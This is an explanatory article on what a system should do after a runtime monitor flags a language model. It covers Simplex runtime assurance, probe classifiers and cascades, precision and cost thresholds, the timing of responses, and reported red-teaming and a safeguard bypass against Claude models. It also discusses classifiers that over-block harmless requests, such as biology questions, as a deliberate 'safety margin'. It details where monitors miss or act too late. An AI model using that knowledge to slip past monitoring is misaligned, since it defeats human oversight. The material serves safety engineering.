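# What to do when a runtime monitor flags a language model: designing the response

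## The problem, and the Simplex architecture as a model for it

A runtime monitor watches a language model write or act, and raises a flag when it predicts that what comes next will be bad. The flag has no effect until a rule, called the response policy, turns it into an action.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot that answers questions about medicines whether two drugs are safe to take together. The model is halfway through its answer, and the first sentences are already on the user's screen, when the score from a small classifier attached to the model jumps from 0.30 to 0.86, above the alarm threshold of 0.80 that the designers set. The sentence in progress begins "You can take both as long as". The next words could be dangerous advice or the very warning the user needs.

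A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word. At each step the model processes all the text so far, the user's and its own, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the model again. The designers can therefore have the software stop between any two tokens. They can also have it delete the last fifty, say, and generate again from there. Since the draw is usually random, the second attempt may come out differently. Every token that stays becomes input for all the later ones, so one mistake can spoil the rest of an answer.

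To produce each token, the network computes activations, which are long lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. The classifier in the example is a probe, which reads the activations from one or more layers and turns them into a risk score. A common form is score = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w and b are weights that the designers fitted on examples labelled good or bad, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. Other monitors read the text itself, or the command or payment that a model is about to issue. For each kind of monitor, the designers pick a threshold, and a score above it is a flag. Lowering the threshold reduces misses (harmful continuations with no flag) but produces more false alarms (flags on harmless continuations).

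After a flag, the system has fairly few options. It can backtrack, discarding some of the text and continuing from an earlier point. It can resample, drawing several new continuations and choosing among them. It can steer the same model by changing its activations as it writes. It can stop, or abstain with a fixed refusal. It can hand the conversation to another model or call a person. It can also log the flag and carry on. In the medicines case, some of these options are no longer fully available because the first half of the answer has passed its commit point, the moment after which text or an action cannot be withdrawn.

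Control engineers have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. They let an unverified component run a machine, but monitor the component and override it when necessary. This approach is called runtime assurance, and its best-known design is the Simplex architecture.

### How Simplex works

The Simplex architecture grew out of an industrial problem: people were afraid to update the software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose line manager blocked a process improvement that had already worked in a pilot plant, because the last change to the control code had taken the whole process down. Redundant computers that vote on each command don't solve this problem, because an upgrade has no effect until a majority of the computers run it, and at that point a bug in the new code makes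 the system fail.

Sha and his co-authors addressed this by pairing two controllers that need not agree, as long as both meet the same safety requirements, much as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep passengers alive. They demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that software has to keep balanced on its end. Audience members could put any bug into the application software, and they reported that the changes could improve the control but never degrade it.

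Lui Sha summed up the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with sorting. Suppose a programmer can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. The fast program runs first, inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. A quick pass then checks whether the list is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the items, so the result is always correct whatever the fast program does.

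Sorting is an easy case because checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Often nobody can say whether a command to an aircraft's control surfaces is the right one, so Sha proposed checking the state the command would lead to. The command goes through if a simple, trusted controller could keep the aircraft stable from that state.

The Simplex architecture has three parts: a capable advanced controller that nobody can fully verify, a simpler baseline controller that engineers trust, and a decision module that chooses between them. On each cycle, the decision module reads the machine's state and predicts where the advanced controller's next command would take it. It passes the command on only if the resulting state would be recoverable, meaning that the baseline controller could still keep the machine safe from there. Otherwise, it switches to the baseline controller.

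Being recoverable is a stricter condition than having been safe so far. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no driver or computer can now prevent the crash. If a car can brake at one unit of deceleration, stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/2, so the state is recoverable only if v²/2 is no more than the distance to the wall. At two units from the wall, the car can still stop in time from a speed of 2, but from a speed of 3 it would need 4.5 units.

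Hobbs and colleagues also describe a case in which the method saved a life. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In Simplex terms, the pilot was the advanced controller and the baseline controller was a single fixed manoeuvre. The decision module kept projecting the path that manoeuvre would take from the jet's current position, and triggered the manoeuvre when the path, plus a buffer, met the ground on a terrain map.

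In the Simplex architecture, a neural network can be the controller instead of a pilot. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) reports tests of the architecture with deep-learning controllers on an inverted pendulum and a small rover.

### The safety argument

The argument for Simplex rests on three premises: the system starts in a recoverable state; the switch always happens before the system leaves the set of such states; and from any recoverable state, the baseline controller keeps the system safe for as long as it stays in charge. If all three hold, the system is never unsafe. While the advanced controller runs, the system is in a recoverable state, and every recoverable state is safe. After a switch, the baseline controller keeps the system safe, by the third premise. If the advanced controller later regains control in a recoverable state, the same reasoning applies.

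The safety argument doesn't require the advanced controller to be any good, which makes it attractive to anyone who wants to use a neural network. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, proved a version of the argument with PVS, a program that checks proofs, and treated the advanced controller as a black box. But in their worked example, a vehicle that must stop short of a wall, they had to assume that the black box never accelerates beyond a stated maximum. The monitor checks the vehicle only at intervals, and without a limit on how far the vehicle can move between checks, no switching rule would act early enough.

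This protection also restricts the advanced controller: the weaker the fallback, the smaller the range of conditions in which the advanced controller may operate. The Boeing 777, for example, has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Sha points out that the aircraft under its normal controller should therefore stay inside the envelope that the secondary controller can handle.

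### The mapping to language models

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) applies the framework to foundation models almost term by term. It treats a deployed model as a system whose next state depends on the current state, the model's action and outside uncertainty: s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t), ξ(t)). The state includes the dialogue so far and the condition of any tools. An action may be a token, a tool call or a whole plan. An action is admissible if the next state stays in the safe set for every possible value of the uncertainty. On this view, a guardrail is a mechanism that lets only admissible actions through.

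| Part of Simplex | In the F-16 | In a language model system |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled system | The aircraft and the terrain below | The conversation, plus any files, accounts and people the output can affect |
| Advanced controller | The pilot | The primary model, which normally answers |
| Baseline controller | Roll to wings level and pull up | The fallback: a fixed refusal, a safe stop, another model or a person |
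| Decision module | Projected recovery path compared with a terrain map | The monitor, its threshold and the response policy |
| Recoverable states | Those from which the pull-up clears the ground | Partial answers or actions that the fallback can still put right |

The first difficulty in applying this to a language model is that we don't know f, the dynamics. The F-16's computer can project a pull-up because it can calculate the plane's path from physics and get the terrain from a map. No comparable model can compute the chance that a half-written answer about two drugs will harm a reader, since that depends on who is reading, what they already take and whether they ask a pharmacist. Ramnauth and colleagues accept that neither the dynamics nor the safe set is known fully or precisely, and that guardrails rely on learned approximations. There is also no bound on drift, because although one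 more token is usually a small step, one tool call can delete a database.

There is also no agreed set of recoverable states. Ramnauth and colleagues built a system on their framework, the Grounded Observer, and used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and de-escalation in schools. One of their illustrative rules is that a reply to a frustrated user must reach an empathy score of 0.50. If a candidate reply scores 0.21, the observer rejects it and the model generates another. They interpret the shortfall of 0.29 as an approximate distance to the boundary of acceptable behaviour. That seems generous, because somebody chose the 0.50 threshold, on a scale that another program produces, and a different designer could defend 0.40, whereas a car's braking distance is a fact about the car. They also describe a user who says that nobody would care if they disappeared. A reply that recommends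 some rest may pass every check on that turn and still leave the conversation heading toward a harmful outcome.

The fallback may be the weakest part of the mapping. Engineers could verify the F-16's pull-up in advance because it is a single manoeuvre, but language model systems typically have no verified fallback, as Ramnauth and colleagues note. A fixed refusal comes closest, since a reviewer can read its full text in advance. However, its effect depends on where it appears in the answer. If the system cuts the medicines answer after "You can take both" and adds a refusal underneath, the user sees the permission without its condition. A second language model can write a more suitable response, but it is another unverified component. Some newer control designs, including the one in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021), use an unverified baseline controller and check its behaviour at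 run time. For a conversation, that check again needs a model of the dynamics, which is missing.

The second premise of the safety argument is that the switch *always* happens in time, but a probe is right only some of the time, so the guarantee becomes a failure rate. Suppose the monitor misses a fraction m of bad continuations, and the response fails on a fraction r of those it flags, because it comes too late or because the replacement is no better. The share of bad continuations that still end badly is m + (1 − m)r. With invented but plausible values of 10% for m and 20% for r, that share is 28%. Halving m lowers it to 24%, while halving r lowers it to 19%. In this example, a team would gain more from working on the response than on the probe, though the calculation leaves out the good answers that the response spoils.

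Aviation's safety guarantees have limits too. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model of a system no longer hold when the real system departs from that model, and they put the reliability of Auto GCAS at 98%. The difference from language models is that flight engineers can state what their guarantees assume and measure how far reality departs from those assumptions.

Some specialists in runtime assurance would rather not use a language model as the advanced controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and drones in which language models and related models help with perception and planning but do not directly control the machine. This restriction is sensible for a drone but offers little help with a chatbot, whose output is the language model's text.

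### What still transfers

The most useful thing to borrow is probably the decision module's test of whether the fallback can still recover the system. Auto GCAS computes whether the pull-up would still work, rather than rating the pilot's flying. A response policy for a language model can likewise be based on what the fallback can still repair, with the risk score as only one input. In the medicines case, the same score of 0.86 calls for different actions depending on whether the text is on the screen or still in a buffer. Designers can also make more states recoverable, for instance by holding back each sentence until the monitor has scored it.

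The full guarantee holds again in narrow channels. Sha's example is a pump that lets a patient release morphine by pressing a button. Nobody can verify what the patient will do, but the pump must be certifiably safe whatever the patient presses. Similarly, if payment software enforces a spending limit on a purchasing agent, the agent cannot exceed it, even if the model behaves badly and the probe misses it. Such limits cover only properties that ordinary software can check, which excludes most of what makes advice about medicines good or bad.

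Sha also says engineers must verify that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, that the simple one runs in time, and that it works correctly despite those faults. The first requirement is harder to meet than it looks for language models, because a fallback model that reads the conversation so far also reads any faulty text the primary model wrote.

One advantage of runtime assurance, which Hobbs and colleagues stress, is that the safety mechanism does not depend on how the primary controller works inside, so engineers can replace the controller without verifying the safety mechanism again. A language model monitor that reads text or actions keeps much of this independence, but a probe does not, because its weights are fitted to the activations of one network. A new version of the primary model therefore needs a new probe, or at least a fresh test of the old one.

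Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would meet the requirements. Similarly, if a language model's fallback handles a class of requests well enough, designers can send those requests to it without waiting for a flag.

The developers of Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system, also ranked its requirements. The first was to do no harm, the second was not to interfere, and the third was to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report a remark from one pilot during development that helps explain this order. The pilot said that a single false fly-up, in which the jet pulls away from ground it was never going to hit, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

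## Working out what a flag means and what acting on it costs

If pilots might switch off a safety system after one false fly-up, its designers need to know how many of its alarms will be false. That depends on the monitor's accuracy, and often even more on how rare the bad cases are.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor flags 95% of the harmful requests and 0.05% of the harmless ones. That makes 95 true flags and about 500 false ones (0.05% of 999,900). Even with these low error rates, only about 16% of the flags (95 of 595) are correct. This share is called the monitor's precision.

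Bayes' rule gives the precision for any set of rates. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

P(harmful | flag) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The rule is easier to use in odds form, where a flag multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by d/f. Here d/f is 1,900, which is strong evidence, but the odds start at 1 to 9,999, so the flag raises them to only about 1 to 5.

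Catching more of the harmful requests hardly improves precision. A monitor that caught all 100 would have a precision of 17%, while halving the original monitor's false alarm rate would raise its precision to 28%. The base rate π matters most. If one request in 100 were harmful, the original monitor would raise 9,500 true flags and 495 false ones, a precision of 95%. A team that measures precision on a test set that is half attacks will therefore learn little about precision in use.

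The same problem affects individual scores. In the medicines case, the probe's score of 0.86 does not by itself mean an 86% chance of harm. Suppose the designers fitted the probe on equal numbers of good and bad answers, and that in this mix 86% of the answers with this score are bad. The score then multiplies the odds that an answer is bad by 0.86/0.14, or about 6. If one answer in 100 is bad in actual use, the chance that this one is bad is about 6%. Even that may be too high, because an error the probe detects does not always make the final answer fail.

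### Confirming a flag with a second monitor

Checking each flag with a second monitor can raise precision with little extra compute. Suppose the second monitor also catches 95% of harmful requests but has a false alarm rate of 5%, a hundred times that of the first. If it sees only the 595 flagged requests, it confirms about 90 of the 95 true flags and 25 of the 500 false ones. Precision rises from 16% to 78%, but the two monitors together miss five more harmful requests than the first alone. This arithmetic assumes that the monitors make unrelated mistakes. If the same odd phrasing causes both to raise false alarms, the second check removes fewer false flags.

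*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic built to stop people from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its Claude models. The developers generate training examples for the classifiers from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is allowed.

A linear probe on the activations of all the model's layers comes first and scores every token as the model writes. Training it is difficult because each example has only one label for the whole exchange. A harmful answer and a harmless one may open with the same paragraph, and ordinary training would push the probe toward a score of 0.5 throughout that opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token by the probe's current score there. Tokens with low scores barely count, so the probe can rate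 the opening as harmless with little penalty. A high score anywhere in a harmless answer counts heavily, which is appropriate because a single flag in live use blocks everything that follows.

They also smooth the scores so that one odd token cannot raise a flag. They average over 16 tokens in training, and in operation they use a running average that gives recent tokens more weight. In their tests, dropping either the weighting or the smoothing let more attacks through.

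The probe needs almost no extra compute because it uses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

When the probe's score crosses its threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The system then combines the two raw scores, as they stand before the σ step:

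final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

A strongly negative classifier score can cancel a moderately high probe score. The probe keeps its weight at this stage because it adds information. On red-team attempts, the probe's and small classifier's scores agreed less than those of two text classifiers, and using the probe and classifier together let fewer attacks through than using either alone.

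Anthropic ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in a shadow deployment where flags had no effect on users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the final flag rate was 0.05%, so fewer than one escalation in 100 ended in a flag. No product could refuse 5.5% of its traffic based on a probe alone, but escalating that much only takes some extra computation.

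The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged, harmful or not. It is an upper limit on the false alarm rate, but the precision is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 500 flagged queries were harmful.

| System | Compute, relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
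| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus text classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the best supported of these results. In the third system, a small language model read all traffic and used about 77% of the computation. Replacing it with the probe cut the final system's computation to about one-eighth of the third system's and one-fortieth of the second's. The refusal rate did not improve at this last step, and it was lower in two of the earlier systems.

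The robustness figures come from tests by paid attackers. Anthropic gave them eight questions about weapons and offered up to $35,000 for a method that would get the model to answer them. Other language models graded each answer against a list of key details. A method counted as a serious vulnerability if, for more than five of the eight questions, it produced answers at least half as detailed as those of a model without safeguards. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries on the final system and found one such method, but none that worked on all eight questions.

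One discovery is too little to estimate a rate precisely. By a standard calculation for rare events, it is compatible with any rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, a range that includes the rates of all four systems in the table. Anthropic also changed half of the questions and the bounty rules between tests, and the systems protected different Claude models. The results support the claim that the low-compute system is hard to break, but don't establish that it is harder to break than the systems that use more compute.

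### Letting the probe decide the easy cases

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set up the second look differently. Their probes monitor Google's Gemini models for requests for help with cyberattacks, and score only the user's input. They use monitors in sequence, which they call a cascade, with two thresholds. The probe lets a request through if its score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. Only requests in between go to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is prompted to classify them.

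This cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues report in their main results that about 8% of requests reach Flash, but an appendix gives about 3%, which fits the cost figure better. They also warn that the error bars are wide and overlap for most of the settings they compared.

Sending more requests to the language model reduced errors only up to a point, after which they rose again. Flash flagged 14% of harmless questions that resembled attacks, such as requests to explain a past security breach, while the selected probe flagged 7%. But the probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, while Flash missed 14%.

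In Anthropic's cascade, the second classifier contributes to every final flag. When flags are as rare as one in 2,000, confirming each one takes little compute, so an upper threshold above which flags skip the check makes sense mainly if the probe is more reliable than the language model in that range. Precision also depends on how common harmful requests are. The selected probe's false alarm rate on ordinary coding requests was 0.7%. In the example with 100 harmful requests in a million, that rate would produce about 7,000 false flags and about 91 true ones, a precision of just over 1%.

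### When a flag is worth acting on

A flag that is right 16% of the time can still be worth acting on. Let p be the probability that the flagged case is bad, and measure three costs in the same unit:

- L, the cost of continuing when the case is bad
- r, the cost that remains when the system intervenes in a bad case
- k, the cost of intervening when the case was good.

Continuing with a good case costs nothing. The expected cost of continuing is then pL, and that of intervening is pr + (1 − p)k. Intervening is cheaper when pL > pr + (1 − p)k, which rearranges to p(k + L − r) > k, or

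p > k / (k + L − r).

The difference L − r is the harm the intervention averts. When it is much larger than k, even a doubtful flag justifies action.

(The r in this formula is a cost. In the earlier calculation of how many bad continuations still end badly, r was the fraction of responses that fail. If each failed response costs as much as no response, a failure rate of 20% corresponds to a cost of 0.2L.)

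A poor fallback raises the threshold for acting on a flag. Suppose L = 10 and k = 1. With a good fallback that leaves r = 2, the threshold is 1/9, or 11%, so the system should act on a flag that has a 16% chance of being right. With a poor fallback that leaves r = 8, the threshold rises to 1/3, and the system should ignore the same flag. If r is as large as L and k is above zero, no probability justifies intervening.

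A monitor's precision is an average over all its flags, but the rule uses each case's own p. A score far above the threshold usually means a higher chance of harm than one just above it. So even if a monitor's flags are worth acting on overall, many of those near the threshold may not be.

Choosing an alarm threshold amounts to choosing a ratio between L and k, even though many designers will object that they cannot put numbers on either. When Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds, they explicitly gave the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and the miss rate a weight of 5. Because these weights apply to rates, comparing one missed attack with one false alarm also depends on how much harmless requests outnumber attacks, which is vastly. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the weights would make each missed attack about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, even though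 the false alarm rate has ten times the weight.

They also tried a weight of 1 for misses. The false alarm rate of the same type of probe on ordinary requests fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, but its miss rate on short attacks rose from 9% to 17%.

### A budget for false alarms

The same costs give an upper limit on the false alarm rate. Acting on every flag pays, on average, if the harm averted in the bad cases exceeds the harm done in the good ones, that is, if πd(L − r) > (1 − π)fk. Solving for f gives

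f < [π / (1 − π)] × d × (L − r) / k.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of this limit for simulated robot arms. The system responds to a flag by stopping the arm, resetting the scene and starting again. Every failed run in the data ran out of time, so stopping one early saves a little time, while a false alarm ends a run that would have succeeded. With 11% to 14% of runs failing, even an ideal detector that flagged every failure at the first step could interrupt only 2.0% to 3.3% of the good runs before the interruptions did more harm than good.

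Real monitors did much worse. One of them tracked how long it had been since the arm last moved appreciably. On one robot model, its false alarm rate was 7.25%, above the acceptable maximum of 1.0%. Stopping every run at step 168, without a monitor, had a lower cost. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues kept the monitors but replaced the reset with a short scripted recovery movement, the excess cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13. Even then, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening on these two robot models. A language model that gives dangerous advice does more harm than a robot that runs out of time, so a higher false alarm rate would be acceptable for its monitor.

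For language model agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with tools, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured both sides of the trade directly. They ran the same tasks with and without a critic, a small language model that predicts failure. When the critic raised a flag, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's input. The recovery rate is the share of failing tasks that the intervention rescued, and the disruption rate is the share of successful tasks that it broke. Intervention helps if the failure rate exceeds

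disruption rate / (recovery rate + disruption rate).

This is the cost rule with L = 1, k = the disruption rate and r = 1 − the recovery rate. Here p is the failure rate over all tasks, so a team can use the result to decide whether to switch on the critic and response together.

Given one failing and one successful run, the critic scored the failing run higher about 94% of the time. Yet on a set of question-answering tasks, the interventions improved no agent's success rate, and even in the best case they cut one agent's from 64% to 38.5%. They helped a little on ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents follow text instructions and mostly fail. In a pilot there with 50 tasks, intervention rescued about 12% of failures and broke about 56% of successes, which puts the threshold failure rate at 82%. The agent was failing 89% of the time, so the rule predicted a gain. In the full test of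 202 tasks, the best variant raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

### Choosing among several actions

A response policy usually has more than two options, and the same method works for any number of them. The designers estimate what each action costs in a bad case and in a good one, compute its expected cost at the current p, and choose the action with the lowest. The table shows this calculation for the medicines case, using invented costs and assuming that the answer is still in a buffer and the user has seen none of it.

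| Action | Cost if bad | Cost if good | Expected cost at p = 1% | at p = 16% | at p = 40% | at p = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 | **1.0** | 16.0 | 40.0 | 70.0 |
| Hand over to another model | 30 | 2 | 2.3 | **6.5** | 13.2 | 21.6 |
| Fixed refusal | 15 | 8 | 8.1 | 9.1 | **10.8** | 12.9 |
| Call a pharmacist | 5 | 20 | 19.9 | 17.6 | 14.0 | **9.5** |

Continuing is the best choice until p reaches about 3%. The other model is best from there to 29%, the refusal from 29% to 55%, and the pharmacist above 55%. If "You can take both" is already on the screen, the loss from a refusal in a bad case might rise from 15 to 60. The refusal then never has the lowest expected loss, and the policy should switch directly from the other model to the pharmacist at about 42%.

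This way of choosing goes back to a pattern recognition rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class form in which the penalty is 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one, and c for declining, where c is less than one half. If p is the probability of the positive class, the classifier answers "positive" when p is above 1 − c, answers "negative" when p is below c, and declines otherwise. With c = 0.2, it answers only when one class has a probability above 80%.

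Chow's rule is a special case of the cost rule. Declining has the same cost, c, whatever the truth, so k and r both equal c. With L equal to 1, the formula k/(k + L − r) reduces to c. A cascade with two thresholds has the same structure, but uses the language model instead of declining.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities are off, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For a monitor, the usual remedy is calibration, which means adjusting the scores until, say, 20% of the cases that score 0.2 are bad.

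Calibration gets harder over a long task. If an agent takes two steps and each is right 90% of the time, both are right between 80% and 90% of the time, depending on how the errors coincide. Accurate probabilities for single steps therefore don't determine the probability for the whole task. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make this point in general form in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. In their tests on real agent runs of up to 50 steps, agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat an estimate based on the step number alone. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run.

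Even a perfectly calibrated p may not be enough to choose the right action. The cost table assumes that r is the same for every bad case, but some bad cases cannot be rescued. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld agents to the same point and tried each action: continuing, handing over to an expert, or quitting. Among situations with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. The two kinds were mixed together across the whole range of scores, so no threshold could separate them. Calibration cannot separate them either, because it changes the scores but not their order. Calibrating one agent's confidence score reduced its average calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions based on it.

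Training the monitor to predict the measured value of handing over, instead of predicting failure, reduced the average loss compared with the best available action from 0.51 to 0.09. The inputs and the type of model stayed the same.

The expert in that comparison was a program that knows the solution, so a further test on 300 new tasks had a real language model, GPT-5.4, take over instead. A controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over 35% of the tasks and succeeded on 45%. A controller that reacted to predicted failure handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems, where the only intervention was having the same model check its answer. The extra training data also has to come from an environment that developers can rewind, which rules out conversations with real patients.

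### Anthropic's safety margin for Fable 5

Anthropic was unusually open about these costs when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Requests that triggered the model's cybersecurity, biology or chemistry classifiers went to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic warned that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure is not comparable with the 0.05% of queries in the earlier system.

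Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably benign, a band it calls the "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch so that it would miss fewer harmful requests.

The cost rule shows why this can be reasonable. If help with a biological weapon would do 10,000 times as much harm as a needless switch to another model, the threshold is about 0.01%, and the system should intervene even when a request is 99.9% likely to be innocent. A more pleasant fallback lowers k and therefore the threshold, which justifies more false alarms. Anthropic called an answer from the weaker model "a far better experience than an outright refusal", in effect claiming that k is small.

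Some users were affected much more than others. A biologist lost access to Fable 5 for nearly all professional questions, while someone who asked it about cooking lost nothing. In June, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers against new threats.

Misses also had consequences that had little to do with biology or hacking. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on the model after researchers at Amazon reported a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July. By Anthropic's own account, the method exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The miss led to the suspension even though the answers themselves did close to no harm. The classifier that Anthropic trained in response blocks the reported method in over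 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

Anthropic later began blocking fewer biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that a new classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. At launch, Anthropic had blocked almost all biology questions because it had no classifier that could pick out the dangerous ones, and waiting for one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology now mostly get through.

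Raising the alarm threshold would also have reduced the fallbacks, but it would have caused more misses. Retraining can avoid those extra misses if the new classifier gives harmless questions lower scores and dangerous ones high scores. Anthropic states that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research questions (dual-use questions could serve either good or bad ends), but it doesn't report a miss rate alongside the 85% figure.

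Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback. Anthropic does not count these as false alarms because the classifier is designed to flag them, but a vaccine researcher probably would. The company plans to serve such researchers through a separate trusted-access programme. A smaller share of requests from vetted users will be harmful, so any given flag on their requests is less likely to be correct.

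## Working out how much time there is to act

In the medicines case, the best response changed once "You can take both" was on the screen. A response policy therefore has to account for the text that will still reach the user before its action takes effect.

### The timing condition

Safety engineers treat this as a deadline. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), which deals with faults in networked devices, starts the clock when a fault occurs. The time to detect the fault plus the time to react must be shorter than the shortest time in which the fault could cause a failure. For a language model, it helps to divide the reaction into three parts:

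detection delay + confirmation time + switching time + fallback time < time to the commit point.

Here, time is measured from the start of the bad continuation. Confirmation time is how long a second monitor takes to check the flag. Switching time is how long it takes to stop the primary model and start the fallback, and fallback time is how long the fallback then takes to make the situation safe. In the F-16, that is how long the jet takes to level its wings and pull up. Switching can be quick in a Simplex design because, as Hobbs and colleagues explain, the baseline controller computes its response continuously, even while the other controller is in use.

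| Term | Chat that appears as the model writes | Answer that appears only when complete | Agent's tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit point | Each token reaches the screen | The software sends the whole answer | The call executes, if nobody can undo it |
| Detection delay | Tokens from the start of the bad passage to the flag | The same, but harmless if the flag comes before the end | Time from the bad decision to the flag, perhaps several steps |
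| Confirmation time | More text goes out | The user waits | The call waits |
| Switching time | Stop the stream, start the fallback | Discard the draft, start the fallback | Cancel the pending call |
| Fallback time | Time until a correction is on the screen | Time to write a replacement | Time to undo earlier steps |

Suppose a model writes 80 tokens a second straight to the screen. If confirming a flag takes 400 milliseconds, the model writes another 32 tokens, or about 24 words, before the flag is confirmed. Adding a detection delay of 10 tokens (125 milliseconds) and 50 milliseconds to stop the stream brings the total to 575 milliseconds, or 46 tokens. In the medicines example, that is long enough for the model to finish its sentence and start another. The first bad token reaches the screen almost as soon as the model writes it, so an unbuffered stream can meet the deadline only if the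 monitor raises the flag before the harmful text begins.

Monitors that check at intervals must also allow for the time between checks. In *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, the decision module runs once every Δ seconds. It switches to the safe controller if any possible command could take the robot out of the safe region within 2Δ. Looking only Δ ahead would leave the safe controller no time to act after the next check. For a rover with a time limit, *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) similarly subtracts one update period from the time remaining. If a monitor reads text in 32-token chunks, a bad passage may begin just after a check. The model can then generate up to 32 tokens before the monitor reads any of the passage, and 32 more during a 400-millisecond check.

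These times also need a margin. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reports that a Simplex design stayed safe in simulation, but physical tests required a different prediction horizon because the model of the machine omitted some of its dynamics. A chatbot's delays vary with server load and conversation length, so designers should plan for slow cases, not the average.

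### Moving the commit point

Designers can often move the commit point instead of speeding up the monitor. The table compares the options for a 160-token answer generated at 80 tokens a second, using the 575 milliseconds from the example. The sentence-by-sentence row assumes 10-token sentences and a faster, 36-millisecond check.

| Design | Bad text that gets out | Wait for a harmless answer |
|---|---|---|
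| Hold the whole answer | None, if the monitor catches it | First word after 2 seconds, plus the last check |
| Hold the latest 46 tokens | None, if the response takes effect within 575 milliseconds | Everything appears 0.6 seconds late |
| Check each sentence before release | None, if the monitor flags the sentence where the harm starts | First sentence after 0.16 seconds |
| Stream, then retract | About 46 tokens, briefly | None |
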